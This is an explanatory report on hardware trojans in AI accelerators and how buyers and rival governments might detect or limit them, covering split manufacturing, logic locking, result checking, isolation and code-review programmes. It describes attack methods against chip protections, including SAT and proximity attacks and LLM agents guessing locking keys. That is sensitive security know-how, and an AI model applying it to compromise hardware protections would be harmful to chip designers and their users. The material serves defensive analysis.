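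The larger drawback is the shortage of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. His office had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei has expanded since. But even twice that number would be less than the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in late 2026. A rule that keeps foreign chips out of state-funded projects therefore leaves some of those projects with less computing power than they could have bought.

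Chinese AI chips can also depend on foreign suppliers. Analysts found TSMC silicon in Huawei's accelerators, and TechInsights reported in 2025 that some also contained memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Many Chinese designers still use American design software, and Washington briefly stopped its sale to China in 2025. A Chinese buyer worried about hidden American functions has less to fear from an Ascend chip than from an H20, but some of the parts and tools used to make the Ascend may still have come through companies that the United States can pressure.

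### Whom a trusted foundry protects

A trusted foundry directly addresses only one of the four threat models, in which the foundry deceives the designer. Even then, it mainly protects the state that controls the factory. An accredited factory would still manufacture a trojan that an IP supplier had hidden in a licensed block, or gates added by corrupted design software or by an engineer at the chip designer who works for a foreign service. Accrediting design companies and offering a library of approved circuit blocks reduce these risks, but large accelerators contain far more outside design work than such a library could replace.

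An American trusted foundry may be no improvement for a foreign customer. A Chinese cloud company worries that Washington will use Nvidia or its suppliers against it, and moving production from Taiwan to Arizona puts the factory itself under US law, including the Defense Production Act. American buyers would have the same objection to an accelerator from a Beijing-approved factory. Security clearances could increase the risk, because they give a government workers who are used to secret work and face prison for revealing it.

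Most countries cannot build an alternative. In March 2025 TSMC put its planned investment in Arizona at $165 billion, and that site still depends on designs, memory and machines from elsewhere. A government in Southeast Asia or the Gulf that wants modern AI chips must buy them from a supply chain that another state can influence. It could make a few sensitive parts, such as a chip that holds encryption keys, in an older factory that it controls. That would protect the keys while they stay on that chip, but not the data that the accelerator has to decrypt before processing it.

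## Can a chip from an untrusted factory be used safely?

A chip designer that needs a modern process usually has to send its layout to a factory it does not control, because no trusted foundry can make anything like an H200. The designer can hide part of the circuit so that the factory doesn't know where a trojan would do harm. The user can check the chip's answers on a trusted machine or limit what the chip can reach. Hiding the circuit protects only against the factory, but the user's two options also help a customer who distrusts the designer, such as a Chinese buyer of Nvidia's chips.

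### Splitting a chip between two factories

Foundries build a chip from the bottom up, starting with the transistors and finest wires and finishing with the wider wires. In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the lower part, and a trusted factory with older equipment adds the remaining wires. The first foundry sees the gates but not all the connections between them, so it has trouble choosing where to put a trojan.

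In 2011, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a programme to develop split manufacturing. By then the leading foundries were abroad or foreign-owned, and the accredited American ones could not supply everything the government needed, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2013). In one trial, GlobalFoundries in Singapore made the lower layers of 130 nm test chips and IBM's factory in Vermont added the upper wiring. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) reports that memory circuits made this way ran at the same clock speed as those made entirely in Singapore. Chips from other trials had almost no manufacturing faults and lost about 5% of performance.

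Design software places connected gates close together, which makes the missing wires easier to guess. In 2013 researchers introduced the proximity attack, which joins each loose end to the nearest plausible partner. It recovered an average of 96% of the missing connections in test circuits with at most about 3,500 gates. A later attack, which added clues such as the direction of each cut wire, defeated most of the protections proposed until then, according to *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017).

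Large circuits resist these attacks much better. In Perez and Pagliarini's figures, the later attack recovered 93% of the connections in a circuit of 3,513 gates but 17% in one of 94,249. In a circuit of 847,000 gates, the best proximity attack guessed about 5% of the connections correctly. If a trojan needed three hidden connections and the foundry had a 5% chance of guessing each one, it would get all three right about once in 8,000 attempts. A GPU is easier to attack than its size suggests because it repeats the same arithmetic unit thousands of times, so a foundry that worked out the wiring of one unit would know the wiring of the others.

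Designers can hide more by moving extra wires into the upper layers or connecting gates misleadingly in the lower ones. One such defence increased the area of the 3,513-gate circuit by 16.7%. Another reduced the attacker's correct guesses to zero with an overhead below 10%, also on small circuits.

The practical obstacles are larger. The two factories' processes must match closely enough for one to connect its wires to the other's, and both companies must agree to work this way. Ready-made memory blocks typically use four or five layers of wiring, so a split at a lower layer cuts through them, and their suppliers do not sell partial blocks. An American trusted foundry with a 12 nm process probably could not add the finest wires of a much newer chip. It would have to take over at a higher layer, so the untrusted foundry would make more of the circuit. Perez and Pagliarini wrote in 2020 that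 split manufacturing was not part of the commercial supply chain, and no maker of AI accelerators appears to have adopted it since.

### Locking the circuit with a key

Logic locking adds gates that make the circuit work correctly only with a secret key. The foundry builds the locked circuit without the key, and the designer loads the key into protected memory on the finished chip. The memory guard from the example of a licensed circuit block computes *valid* AND *owner*. A designer could lock it with two key bits:

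allow = (valid AND (owner XOR k₁)) XOR k₂

XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so the guard works correctly only if both key bits are 0. A real lock has many more key bits and also uses gates whose correct key bit is 1, so the foundry cannot assume that every bit is 0.

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, showed how to find such keys with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The attacker needs the locked netlist and a working chip. The solver finds an input for which two possible keys give different outputs, and the attacker runs that input on the chip. In the memory guard example, the chip outputs 0 when *valid* = 0 and *owner* = 0, which rules out both keys with k₂ = 1. It outputs 1 when *valid* = 1 and *owner* = 1, which rules out k₁ = 1, leaving one of the four possible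 keys. On larger circuits, a single input can rule out an enormous number of keys. The attack unlocked 418 of 441 test circuits (95%), and all six locking methods the researchers examined were vulnerable.

The same approach works on split manufacturing if the attacker treats every possible connection as part of a key. Perez and Pagliarini list a 2019 attack of this kind that recovered a logically equivalent circuit even for a design with 94,249 gates. A foundry making the first batch has no working chip to test, but it can buy one once the product is on sale and then alter the masks for a later batch.

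Designers responded with locks that let each question eliminate very few keys. These locks usually need a distinctive piece of extra circuitry, which attackers learned to find and remove. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) reports that most schemes have been broken by at least one attack, and that attacks that don't need a working chip now dominate. One such attack uses machine learning to predict how the gates were originally connected, and reached up to 100% accuracy on some locks.

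A lock called SCONE, presented in 2025, was broken about a year later. It gave the circuit extra inputs, which were supposed to multiply the number of combinations an attacker had to try. But Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, pointed out that the extra inputs were computed from the original ones by a fixed rule. A circuit with three original inputs and two extra ones appears to have 32 input combinations, but only eight can occur. In the version that builds the circuit computing the extra inputs into the chip, they recovered the exact rule from every locked netlist they tested, including that of an ARM Cortex-M0 processor. They also proposed a repair that withstood the same attacks.

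Researchers keep proposing new locks. Karn and colleagues encrypt a list of the circuit's gates with a standard cipher, build the scrambled circuit, and add a second circuit that corrects its outputs. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) broke four well-known kinds of lock with little computation and introduced another that resisted the SAT and structural attacks tried against it. This resistance is modest evidence of safety, since earlier locks also resisted the attacks known when they appeared.

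Attackers can now use AI models to guess the keys to locked circuits. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an OpenAI GPT model guessed the correct key in 69 of 120 replies, and at least once for each of six locks, while Anthropic's Claude models guessed correctly in 6 of 150. Without a working chip, an attacker cannot tell whether a guess is right. Even a repeated answer can be wrong, as when a Claude model gave the same wrong key for one lock in all ten replies.

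A lock with 128 key gates would add almost nothing to a chip with billions of gates, although a badly placed gate can slow the circuit. The protected memory that holds the key adds more overhead. Locking can also create weaknesses. In an example from *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* (2025), loading a wrong locking key opened a path that carried part of an encryption key to an output.

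Two studies have applied these ideas to AI hardware. *LLA* (2025) adds key-controlled switches to an accelerator's array of multipliers, so that a locked AI model runs properly only on a chip with the right key. *REDACTOR* (2025) moves part of a neural-network accelerator into programmable logic, which the designer configures after manufacture so that the foundry never sees what that part does. *LLA* mainly defends against model theft. A foundry could still attack the clock or the power supply, which it can recognise without a key.

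### Filling the empty space

A finished layout always has some gaps between its cells, and a foundry would need them to add extra gates. Designers already put filler cells into gaps for manufacturing reasons, but an attacker can remove these cells without affecting the circuit. Filling the gaps with self-test circuits is a stronger defense, because the test fails if someone removes them. According to *Security Closure of IC Layouts Against Hardware Trojans* (2022), some of these designs need more input pins as the filling grows, which makes them impractical for large chips.

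Eslami, Johara and colleagues (2025), in *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure*, describe a way to close the gaps without adding anything. Their method finds every region with at least 20 adjoining empty sites and moves the surrounding cells slightly inwards until no such region remains. They report a negligible effect on speed, power and area for twelve small circuits in a 45 nm process. They tested the method only in design software and made no chips.

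A contest at 7 nm gave a less encouraging result. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues had 23 designers in four teams protect six encryption circuits, while three attackers tried to insert 36 trojans. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080. Nobody could use filler cells. The defenders made insertion harder, and the winning team removed every large gap from one of the most difficult circuits. But the attackers' most aggressive method, which could rearrange existing cells to make room, placed every trojan in every protected layout.

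Most of those altered layouts broke manufacturing rules, and a real attacker would have had to repair the violations by hand. During the contest, the attackers' automatic tools produced a layout with no violations in 1 of 108 cases, and the attackers raised this to 18 by improving their methods afterward. Filling the empty space may be most useful together with inspection, because an attacker who has to move many cells leaves more changes for a designer to find by comparing photographs of the chip with the original layout. Filling the space does not prevent attacks that need no space, such as altered dopants or swapped cells.

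### Checking the answers

A customer can sometimes ignore what is inside a chip and verify what comes out of it. In *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016), a fast chip from an untrusted foundry returns an answer together with a proof that the answer is right, and a slower chip from a trusted factory checks the proof. ("ASIC" means a chip built for one particular task.)

The method represents a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The checker asks the fast chip random questions about the last layer. The replies reduce a claim about that layer to a claim about the one before, and so on back to the inputs, which the checker already knows. The chance that a wrong answer passes is below

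(log₂ Y + 5d log₂ G) / p

where Y is the number of outputs, d the number of layers, G the number of operations in each layer, and p the size of the number system. With 20 layers of 65,536 operations, 65,536 outputs and a 61-bit p, this is less than one in a quadrillion, however clever the trojan is.

Wahby and colleagues noted that in earlier systems, producing the proof took at least 100,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. Their own design needed much less, but it beat a trusted chip doing the whole job alone only when the untrusted factory was more than a decade ahead of the trusted one. Even then, the advantage was about two to three times, on suitable calculations such as large batches of elliptic-curve multiplications. GlobalFoundries introduced its 12 nm process only about four years before Nvidia launched the H100, which uses the same TSMC process as the H200. Because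 that gap is much shorter than a decade, the general method would probably not beat a trusted chip working alone on AI calculations.

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that checks a matrix product with much less computation than redoing the multiplication. Suppose the suspect chip returns C as the product of A and B. The checker picks a random vector r whose entries are 0 or 1, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and compares them. The checker must pick r after C is fixed.

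Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty chip returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15), so A(Br) is (41, 93). Cr is (41, 94), so the checker detects the error. The vector (0, 1) also exposes it, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) do not, so the test succeeds for two of the four vectors.

In exact arithmetic, a single round misses a wrong answer with probability at most one half. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains why. If C is wrong, AB − C has a non-zero entry in some column k. Once the other entries of r are fixed, at most one of the two choices for entry k can make the error cancel out. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of missing a wrong answer is below one in a million.

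Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, and one round of the test takes 3n². For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, one round takes about 1/1,365 as many multiplications as the full calculation, and twenty rounds take about 1.5% as many. One round is enough if the checker picks the entries of r from a large range of numbers instead of just 0 and 1.

The test takes longer on real hardware than this arithmetic suggests. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) timed ten rounds on three kinds of chip, including Nvidia's H100. Run one after another, the rounds took 3% to 12% as long as the multiplication, even for matrices of size 16,384 or more, where the formula gives about 0.2%. GPUs do much less arithmetic per second when they multiply a matrix by one vector than when they multiply it by another matrix. Running all ten rounds together made the test six to seven times faster on the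 H100.

A checker also has to receive the results. An H200 can multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in about 0.14 milliseconds at best. Sending every 34-megabyte result to a separate machine would require roughly 240 gigabytes a second, about four times what the chip's ordinary connection to its server carries in one direction, so a data centre could check only a random sample this way. Running the check on the suspect GPU would avoid the traffic, but a trojan could falsify it.

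### What rounding does to the test

Freivalds' test assumes exact numbers, but GPUs round almost everything they calculate. Even an honest chip's C differs slightly from the exact product, so A(Br) and Cr don't match perfectly. The checker has to accept differences up to some limit, and a trojan can hide errors below it. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), in which a protected part of the processor checks a GPU's work, sets the limit by measuring honest GPU runs.

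The limit is loose for BF16, the 16-bit number format that most AI training uses, because it rounds each number by up to about 0.4%. If 4,096 entries each have a rounding error of about 0.2% in a random direction, the errors typically add up to 64 × 0.2%, or about 13% of one entry. A smaller error in a single entry would be hidden by the rounding. A 1% error in every entry would stand out, because it would cause about five times as much deviation as the rounding. The hidden errors would often be harmless, since AI models tolerate small inaccuracies, but an attacker could choose where to put them.

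The alternative is to convert the numbers to integers, which a chip can multiply exactly. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) did this for large language models. The conversion changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4.

Merbaum and colleagues also had to adapt Freivalds' test, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step multiplies a matrix by a single vector, and the test would take as much computation as the multiplication itself. They therefore process each matrix of weights once in advance with an error-correcting code. Any error in an answer then spreads over many positions, so the checker needs to look at only a few random ones.

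In the main test, a remote server did the large multiplications, while a laptop without a separate graphics chip checked them and did the remaining steps. The laptop produced 7 to 15 checked tokens a second from Llama 4, which it could not run on its own. FlashProve, Anthropic's cryptographic proof system, took about 59 seconds on an H100 to prove one token from the same model.

Merbaum and colleagues designed the system for customers who distrust a cloud company, but the check works the same way if only the server's GPU is untrustworthy. A second version also hides the inputs. The trusted machine adds a random-looking mask to each vector before sending it, then removes the mask's effect from the result. This should block many trojan triggers, because an attacker who hides a signal in a document can no longer predict what numbers the GPU will receive. It also keeps users' data from a GPU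 that might leak it, though the GPU still has access to the model's weights. In this version, a trusted H200 that passed work to an untrusted one used 19 to 27 milliseconds of its own time per token. A buyer who trusts no H200 would need a different trusted accelerator in that role.

Other recent systems are less complete. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen parts of the calculations of models with up to 70 billion parameters, but so far uses Freivalds' test only as a separate diagnostic. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses the test to measure how much work a GPU is doing. No large AI company appears to check its accelerators' results this way in ordinary operation, and most of the research covers running trained models rather than training them.

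### Limiting what a bad chip can do

A buyer can also repeat some of the work on another maker's chips and compare the answers, which needs no cooperation from the chip's designer. Wahby and colleagues warned that comparing chips from two foundries gives no assurance if the foundries collude. TSMC makes both Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, so comparing the two could expose a dishonest Nvidia but might miss a change that TSMC had made to both. A Chinese laboratory could compare Nvidia's H200 with a Huawei chip made by SMIC, so that both the designer and the foundry differ. Huawei's chip might have its own trojan, but a wrong answer would escape notice only if both chips gave it.

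Recomputing 1% of the work on a chip half as fast would take about 2% as much chip time as the original work. If a trojan corrupted 299 answers, the buyer would have a 95% chance of recomputing at least one of them. If it corrupted only one, the chance would be 1%. Answers from different makers' chips differ slightly because of rounding, and a tiny difference can change a word in a language model's output and everything after it, so the buyer would have to feed both chips the same text and compare their numbers at each step.

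Data centres already check for wrong answers because ordinary chips sometimes produce them. When a chip makes an error without reporting a fault, often because of a manufacturing defect or wear, it is called silent data corruption. Google engineers reported in 2021 that they found a few processor cores with this problem in every several thousand machines. Meta said that silent data corruption caused six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Google said in 2023 that it expected such errors to affect the training of its largest Gemini model every week or two. It replayed calculations to locate faulty machines and tested idle machines.

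These tests would probably catch a trojan that makes chips age faster, because it causes errors in ordinary calculations. Like factory tests, they would miss one that waits for a rare trigger. Replaying a suspicious calculation on a different machine would help only if that machine didn't have the same trojan.

Isolation guards against leaks and outside signals. An operator can block the GPU servers from the internet, allow only approved connections, and reserve each machine for one customer so that strangers cannot run programs that trigger an attack. Wahby and colleagues also assumed that the untrusted chip could communicate only with its checker, and suggested separate power supplies so that the chip could not spy on the checker by measuring its power use.

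A public chatbot cannot be completely isolated, because it has to send its answers to outside users. If a trojan could hide one bit of data in every token, a 256-token reply would be long enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes stronger equipment. Devices on the cables between AI chips could intercept the traffic and check it against the declared work, and small trusted clusters could rerun samples of that work. These measures were designed to check whether states keep agreements, but a buyer could use them to check its own chips. Some could be added to existing data centres, but many have not been built or tested against a determined attacker. Firewalls, restricted networks and screening for faulty chips, by contrast, are ordinary practice.

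| Method | Wrong answers | Leaks | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' test on a trusted machine | Catches those above the rounding limit in the products it checks | No | No |
| Recomputing samples on another maker's chips | Catches frequent errors, rarely single ones | No | No |
| Screening for silent data corruption | Catches wear and defects, not rare triggers | No | No |
| Isolating the network | Blocks triggers sent from outside | Blocks most network routes | Blocks remote commands, not a counter |
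| Masking the inputs | Blocks triggers hidden in the data | Protects users' data, not the weights | Blocks triggers hidden in the data, not a counter |

No method in the table can keep a chip running if a trojan inside it cuts the clock or the power when a counter runs out, so the buyer can only prepare to lose the chips. The buyer could keep some capacity from another designer and foundry, and save its work often enough to restart there. Spare chips of the same model, left switched off, could also help if the counter measures operating hours, because it would not advance in storage. The spares would then work until they had run for as many hours as the chips that stopped.

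## Can a seller prove to a rival government that its chips are clean?

Since the 1990s, sellers of software and network equipment have tried to reassure suspicious governments by letting selected experts read their source code. The best-documented attempt was by a Chinese seller in Britain.

### Britain's Huawei centre

In 2010 Huawei, which supplied much of Britain's telephone network, agreed with the government to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre. Its staff needed the same security clearance as Britain's intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it, typically for six months. From 2014 a board supervised the centre's independence. Its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a senior Huawei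 executive.

The building was secure enough to hold all of Huawei's source code, and engineers could test products there on copies of the operators' networks. In 2018 a staff of 38 evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Some were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and memory errors in code that strangers could reach over the network. The NCSC attributed the flaws to bad engineering, not to the Chinese state, but nobody could have ruled out that someone had left one or two of them on purpose.

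The centre also struggled to show that the code it read was the code in use. Network equipment runs a binary, the machine-readable file that a program called a compiler produces from source code. To connect the two, the centre had to compile Huawei's source code itself and get a file equivalent to the one Huawei had released. It usually couldn't, for several reasons:

- Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier products.
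- Some of its tools could turn the same source code into different binaries on different occasions.
- Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly.

Huawei had managed a repeatable build for one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on software they did not have. The NCSC had asked Huawei for better control of its versions in 2010. In 2016 the centre described many of the same problems in a report, which Huawei rejected.

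By the end of 2020, Huawei had supplied matching source code for eight product builds and promised to do so for all its network products in Britain, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). That was ten years after the centre opened. Huawei had also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, but the board still saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of its products.

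The ownership arrangement gave Huawei several ways to obstruct the centre's work, intentionally or not. The accounting firm Ernst & Young, which audited the centre's independence every year, found that in 2020 Huawei had been late in filling six of nine requests for hardware. Huawei had also been late to renew the letter that authorised the centre's director to manage its money and staff. A contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. The board concluded that none of this had compromised the centre's independence that year.

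The US government disrupted the arrangement more than Huawei did. In May 2020, new US rules restricted Huawei's access to chips, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer vouch for some products once Huawei changed their components. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*, the British government decided that July to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. Being on the US Entity List also made the centre less productive, so in November Huawei moved it into a separate company that was not on the list.

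The UK government's *Final Huawei Designation Notice* begins by citing Huawei's control from China and cyber-attacks by the Chinese state. The ministers' formal reasons did not depend on finding a backdoor. After ten years of inspections, Britain knew Huawei's code in detail, but reviewing code could not resolve an objection to the Chinese government.

### Source code in guarded rooms

Western companies have accepted similar reviews to sell in Russia, where the security service, the FSB, and a defence agency called FSTEC inspect foreign products before approving them. FSTEC reviewed the source code of 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013 and 28 in the following three years, according to Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017).

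The companies tried to control what the reviewers could take away. SAP, a German software company, let them work at its site in Germany, and the American security company McAfee hosted them in the United States. IBM insisted on rooms it controlled. Engineers from Russian testing firms could read the code in these "clean rooms" but could not copy or alter it.

Symantec, another American security company, stopped taking part in 2016 because it considered one of the testing firms too close to the Russian state. It could then no longer get approval to sell some of its products in Russia. US officials feared that the reviewers would look for flaws to exploit, but none who spoke to Reuters could point to a hack that a review had made possible. A reviewer can remember a flaw without copying any code, so the lack of known cases is only modest reassurance.

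Microsoft lets governments inspect its code through a standing programme instead of negotiating with each one. More than 100 agencies from over 40 countries and international organisations take part, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*. They can read code online or visit one of several centres, including one in Beijing. Visitors can compile parts of the code and compare individual binaries with the ones Microsoft ships, according to its *Transparency Centers*. This is a limited version of the check that HCSEC could not complete.

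A visit lasts between a day and two weeks, and the review network has eight workstations. If eight engineers each read 2,000 lines a day for ten working days, they would cover 160,000 lines, about 0.3% of the roughly 50 million in Windows. A visiting agency therefore has to know what it wants to examine, such as the random-number generator.

This openness has not protected Microsoft's sales to the Chinese state. China was one of the programme's first members, and Microsoft later made a special edition of Windows for Chinese government offices. A few agencies adopted it, but not as widely as Microsoft had hoped, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China*. By May 2026, five of six Chinese government purchasing guides did not recommend Microsoft products, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft told Google it was overreacting in 2010*. Beijing has promoted domestic software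 since 2017, so better evidence about Windows might have made little difference.

### Open roots of trust

A seller can also publish part of a design for anyone to read. The two best-known hardware examples, OpenTitan and Caliptra, are both roots of trust. OpenTitan, which Google started in 2019 with lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, is a design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began in 2022, is a block built into larger chips such as processors and GPUs. When the larger chip starts up, Caliptra records a fingerprint of the firmware before the firmware runs, and can sign that record for an outside party to check.

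Anyone can read the RTL of these designs, simulate it and prove rules about it without the confidentiality agreements that come with licensed blocks. A Chinese laboratory and an American one can run the same proof and compare results. But public code still contains mistakes. OpenTitan had been public for more than six years when AI agents run by MacDonald and colleagues found five previously unknown security flaws in it.

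Openness also ends well before the finished chip. Suppose that Nvidia builds Caliptra into a GPU and a buyer in Shanghai wants to know whether the block in the silicon is the published one. Several things could have gone wrong:

1. Nvidia could have edited the RTL before using it.
2. The layout uses the foundry's standard cells, whose drawings are confidential, so Nvidia cannot simply publish it.
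3. The memory that holds the keys and the circuit that produces random numbers usually come from other suppliers as closed blocks.
4. The foundry could have altered the masks.
5. Whoever loaded the keys at the factory could have kept copies.

To check a chip, the buyer would have to open a sample and compare it with a layout it does not have. A root of trust is at least small enough to photograph in days, rather than the years a whole chip would take.

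Even if Caliptra were a perfect root of trust, it would verify only the firmware. The rest of the GPU would still be Nvidia's closed design, and a trojan there could cut the clock signal without involving Caliptra.

### Hardware that both sides could trust

Some researchers want to build devices that rival states could inspect together, usually so that each state can prove to the other that it is keeping an arms control agreement about how it trains or uses AI models. The proof is worthless if one side has tampered with the equipment, so the designers face the same problem as a suspicious chip buyer.

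*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could check them, encrypt them and sign statements about them. It might certify that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, and reveal nothing else about the model. The device would erase its keys if anyone broke into the enclosure.

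The processor's design would be open source, and all parties could audit it. It would act as a gateway attached to every chip, so a trojan in a closed GPU could contact the outside world only through a processor whose design the buyer had read. The gateway would not stop a trojan that waits for a counter to run out.

The guarantee processor would then become the most attractive target. Petrie and colleagues say that its supply chain would have to be secured and monitored to the satisfaction of all parties, but this describes the goal more than a way to reach it. Each side could supply its own guarantee processor, with the two placed in a row so that a leak would have to get past both, but either side could then stop the chip.

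The proposal also raises a concern that Beijing has already voiced about the H20. The guarantee processor could require a firmware update about every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived. The chip's owner, a group of states, or someone in between could set these rules. If Washington set them, a Chinese buyer would own a chip with a disclosed kill switch. Petrie and colleagues expect US export controls to be one of the main reasons for developing the technology, which would probably make Beijing less willing to accept it.

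*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. It also suggests a jointly trusted data centre, though it calls this "a tall order". A state would declare what its chips had been doing, and inspectors would rerun a sample of that work in the data centre, which both sides would have to trust not to leak the models and data involved.

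The building would need AI chips, and each side would distrust the other's, so it could contain both Nvidia and Huawei machines that checked each other's answers. Secrecy would depend on the building, so the two governments could cut off outside connections, shield the walls and destroy every chip that left. That would be practical for a small cluster but not for a commercial cloud company.

Baker and colleagues describe the arrangement that depends least on any one device, with six largely independent layers of verification. The first uses security features built into the AI chips. They list untrusted suppliers among its severe security challenges, and checking whether a scanned chip matches its source code among the open research problems. The next two layers are separate devices that both sides would vet: taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.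 The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage.

A tap could reveal a chip sending data it should not, regardless of who made the chip. The sensors would be less useful against trojans, because a small trojan uses far too little power for them to detect. The layers that rely on people could catch a seller secretly cooperating with its government, which might not show up in any examination of the chip.

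The chance of keeping a hidden function in a chip secret depends heavily on how many people know about it. If ten people know and each has a 1% chance of exposing it in any year, the chance that the secret lasts ten years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If only one person knows, it is about 90%. The 1% is a guess, and an intelligence agency would pick people less likely to talk. Both the United States and China also punish people who reveal secret intelligence work.

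| Proposal | What it assumes | Time needed | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Rivals can audit the design and watch it being made | Under two years for one version, though early versions may be less secure | Manufacture of the processor |
| Jointly trusted data centre | Both sides accept the building and its staff | Years of research | The AI chips inside it |
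| Security features in the AI chip | The chip's supplier is honest | Some exist now, but insecure chips may need replacing | The supplier |
| Cable taps and sensors | Both sides can vet simple devices | Substantial research and testing first | A determined cheat might get round them |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and espionage | Somebody knows and will talk, or will lie badly | Little preparation | The loyalty of those who know |

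Most of these time estimates assume that governments want the technology and will pay for it. The two-year estimate dates from late 2024, and no AI accelerator on sale appears to come with a guarantee processor.

### Trade secrets, negatives and incentives

The strongest practical objection to opening a chip's design is that the seller has no right to show much of it. Suppliers own the blocks that Nvidia licenses, and TSMC owns the standard cells. US export controls also cover the technical information needed to make an advanced chip, so Nvidia would probably need a licence before Chinese engineers could study an H200's layout, even in a guarded room in a third country. The US government would have reason to refuse, since the layout might help Huawei.

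How much it would help is debatable. Huawei couldn't simply copy the layout, because SMIC cannot make the H200's transistors, but Huawei's engineers could learn how Nvidia arranges memory and moves data. These secrets lose value with time, and the H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips.

Reviewers might also find real flaws and not tell the seller. Microsoft runs a separate programme that gives security companies early details of vulnerabilities. In 2025 it curtailed Chinese companies' access after investigating whether a leak had led to hacks of its SharePoint software, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). The restriction applies to countries that make companies report vulnerabilities to the government, as China does. A Chinese reviewer who found a flaw in Nvidia's firmware could face the same conflict over whether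 to tell Nvidia or Beijing first. American reviewers of a Huawei chip might also be tempted to withhold what they found.

No review can prove the absence of a backdoor, as sceptics also argue. Any of the several hundred flaws that HCSEC found could have served as one. But a seller can leave less room for a backdoor by proving that a chip matches a particular layout, that its firmware came from particular source code, and that a Chinese customer received the same version as an American one. The last proof is especially valuable, although Nvidia could hardly have offered it for the H20, which it designed for the Chinese market.

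A seller has a commercial reason to provide evidence that its chips are clean, since it loses customers everywhere if anyone exposes a hidden function. Symantec gave up Russian sales to protect its reputation with other customers. But a secret government order could override the seller's commercial interest, and a buyer cannot tell an honest company from one that has received such an order.

A company could partly solve this by making secret changes harder for itself. If it published a fingerprint of every firmware version it signed, and its chips rejected any version missing from the public list, it could not secretly send a special version to one customer. Its government could still demand a change to the version everyone receives, but then every customer would have a copy to examine. Software developers already use such public lists to detect forged updates.

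### A minimal credible package

A seller could combine these ideas without waiting for new kinds of hardware. The package would have three parts.

Before production, the seller would place the layout and RTL in escrow with an institution both sides accept, and publish a cryptographic hash of the files. The hash would prevent the seller from substituting a cleaner version later, without revealing anything about the design. Engineers chosen by the buyer could then read the RTL in a guarded room, prove properties of it and check that the layout implements it. They would need the foundry's cell drawings and a record of the changes it made while preparing the masks.

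The buyer would pick chips at random from its own deliveries, after they had left the seller's control, and have them opened and compared with the deposited layout. Current methods cannot cover a whole H200, so inspectors would concentrate on the root of trust and on randomly chosen areas. Buyers in different countries could divide the rest of the chip among themselves, because the published fingerprint would show that they were all using the same design.

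The seller could sign its firmware and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. The buyer would compile the firmware in the guarded room and compare the result with the file the seller signed. This would make attestation more useful, because the buyer could check the chip's report against a value it had calculated itself instead of one supplied by Nvidia. HCSEC took ten years to reproduce eight builds, mainly because Huawei had not organised its software with the check in mind. A seller that planned for the check from the start should be much faster.

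Each part covers a gap in the others. Without sampling, the chips might not match the deposited design. Without the RTL, the buyer could confirm only that the foundry had copied the layout correctly, and the layout itself might contain a trojan. Without reproducible firmware, the seller could add a hidden function after the inspection.

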